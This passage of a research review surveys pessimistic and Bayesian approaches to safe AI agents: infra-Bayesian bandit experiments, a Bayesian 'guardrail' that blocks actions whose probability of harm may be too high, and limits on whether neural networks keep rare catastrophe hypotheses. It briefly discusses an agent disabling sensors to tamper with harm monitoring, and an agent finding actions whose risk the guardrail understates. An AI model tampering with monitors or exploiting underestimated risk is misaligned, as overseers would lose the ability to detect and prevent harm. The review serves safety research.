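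*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements a small infra-Bayesian agent for problems with a few possible outcomes and no changing state. In the main test, one arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better-looking arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky and planned for the worse case.

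| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided most catastrophes without needing the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. Each wrong choice there adds 0.4 to regret on average, so a regret of 39.6 means it chose the worse arm about 99 times in a run.

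The risky world was among the agent's hypotheses from the start, so this is evidence about wrong priors, not missing models. Aryal and colleagues also report that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time, so it doesn't achieve the kind of bound Kosoy and Appel proved.

### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others, keeps complete hypotheses but uses them only to check each action an agent proposes, rather than to plan pessimistically. A separate program, which the researchers call a guardrail, blocks an action if the probability of harm might be too high. Any agent could use such a guardrail.

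The argument starts with a committee in which one unknown member has the right theory of the world. Averaging the members' predictions is unsafe because the right member may be in the minority. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is always a safe upper limit. A Bayesian program likewise uses the highest probability that any of its theories predicts, but drops the theories that are too implausible.

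For independent observations, the program can use the model with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. In the robot's original table, model C has a weight of 0.01 and predicts certain harm on the ice, so its product is 0.01. If the other two models predict no harm, the program uses C and blocks the crossing. But if model A, with a weight of 0.90, predicted a 2 percent chance of harm, its product would be 0.018, and the program would use A and estimate the risk at 2 percent. The theorem guarantees a valid limit only after enough data, and doesn't specify how much.

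An agent's observations usually aren't independent, since they depend on its earlier actions. In that case, the program uses the pessimistic imitator's rule to select which theories to keep, and a smaller α keeps more of them. It then uses the highest harm prediction among those theories as an upper limit. This limit is valid at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. In the robot's case, the rule keeps model C when α = 0.005 but drops it when α = 0.02.

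The rule also offers some protection against tampering. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. As long as the sensors work, no observation can distinguish them. If α is small enough, the program probably keeps both theories. It can then block a first attempt to disable the sensors, provided the first theory counts tampering as harm.

The researchers tested the guardrails on a simulated bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards, so there were 1,024 possible lists. They ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps for each setting.

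The guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, while explosions were frequent when α was close to 1. At values in between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. Guaranteeing a valid limit with 95 percent probability would require α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, where the agent does very little.

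Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities was unsafe when it allowed a 10 percent risk per action. An agent that took that risk 25 times would have a 93 percent chance of at least one explosion.

The bandit's true list was always among the 1,024, so this experiment doesn't test misspecification either. The theorem requires the true theory to have some prior weight. In the earlier table with traffic, the program would eventually drop model C and approve the ice. The researchers hope that theories that explain only part of the evidence could remove the need for one complete, correct model. They also leave open how to correct for errors in a learned estimate of the posterior, and how to stop an agent from finding actions whose risk the estimate understates.

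### Do neural networks already do the Bayesian part?

Cohen and Hutter hoped that better heuristics for Bayesian reasoning would be a "rising tide" that also improved approximations of their agent. Large neural networks are an obvious candidate for such a heuristic, and there is a mathematical reason to take them seriously.

Suppose developers draw many tasks from a prior, generate a sequence of data from each, and train a network to predict what comes next. They score it by log loss, which is high when the network gave a low probability to what happened. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) explains that the predictor with the lowest expected loss is exactly the Bayesian average over the tasks. It adapts to each new sequence as if it were updating a posterior, even though its parameters stay fixed after training.

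If the tasks are all computable processes, and each extra bit of description halves a task's weight, that average is Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation and favors simple ones. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) trained networks on the output of a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that can run any program. The results suggest that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

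In that setup, the preference for simple explanations comes from the training data. Ordinary networks may also have an inherent preference for them. The CoinRun agent learned to go right instead of learning to recognize a coin, although one game is weak evidence for a general tendency.

However, the catastrophe twin usually takes more bits to describe than the model it copies, so a preference for simplicity doesn't protect it. Solomonoff induction still gives the twin a small weight, but a network that learned only the simplest explanation would give it none and predict just as well on everything it had seen.

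There are also limits on how good an approximation can be. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 result by Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) notes that even sampling from universal distributions, given the history so far, is hard under standard cryptographic assumptions. Neither result rules out networks that predict very well on the data people care about, as language models evidently do. It is harder to say what good prediction on average implies about rare hypotheses.

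### Why good average predictions are not enough

Li and Teng answer this question for a predictor whose expected log loss over a whole sequence is within η bits of the ideal. Averaged over tasks according to the prior, its extra squared error is at most about 0.69η. In a single task with prior weight w, it can be of order η/w, which is 10,000 if η is 0.01 bits and w is one in a million.

Their proof constructs such a predictor. It starts with an opening stretch of data that has a one-in-a-million probability under the ideal average but is certain in one task. It then replaces the next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips and changes nothing else. Each replacement adds at most one bit of loss, but only in one sequence in a million, so the expected total is at most 0.01 bits. In that task, however, the predictor is useless for 10,000 steps.

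The same arithmetic applies to a catastrophe twin. Suppose the ideal posterior gives the twin a weight of one in a million, and a network behaves as if the weight were one in a billion. The network's expected loss over the whole sequence exceeds the ideal posterior's by less than 0.00001 bits, even if one sequence in a million does come from the twin. But a pessimistic agent with 1 − β = 10⁻⁷ would consider the twin at a weight of one in a million and ignore it at one in a billion.

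Real training data help even less, because they contain no examples of catastrophes that have never happened. Li and Teng also show that a predictor trained on finitely many sequences may give zero probability to a possible event missing from its sample. Changing β cannot restore a hypothesis that has zero weight.

These results concern the worst predictor that fits the description, and real networks may do better. Li and Teng ran no experiments. But they showed that low average loss alone can't establish that a network has kept its rare hypotheses, and low average loss is most of the evidence that large networks are approximately Bayesian.

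Even a perfect predictor of this kind would supply only the average of the hypotheses' predictions, which doesn't show whether a 1 percent chance of the ice breaking reflects ignorance or randomness. Cohen and Hutter's agent is cautious only about ignorance, so it needs the separate hypotheses. Golden Handcuffs needs only the average, but it depends on the tiny probabilities that training may get wrong.

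Li and Teng's theory also suggests a partial remedy. If developers devote a share λ of the training data to an important family of rare tasks, the extra error on that family depends on η/λ, however rare the family was originally. If simulated disasters make up 1 percent of the data and η is still 0.01 bits, that term falls from 10,000 to 1. Ordinary predictions barely get worse, because 99 percent of the data are unchanged.

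The new guarantee also holds only on average, over the simulated disasters, so the network can still make poor predictions about an unusual disaster within the family. Training on more disasters than the prior calls for would also make the network assign disasters a higher probability, so an agent that relied on it would ask for help more often. The developers would again have to decide in advance which disasters matter.
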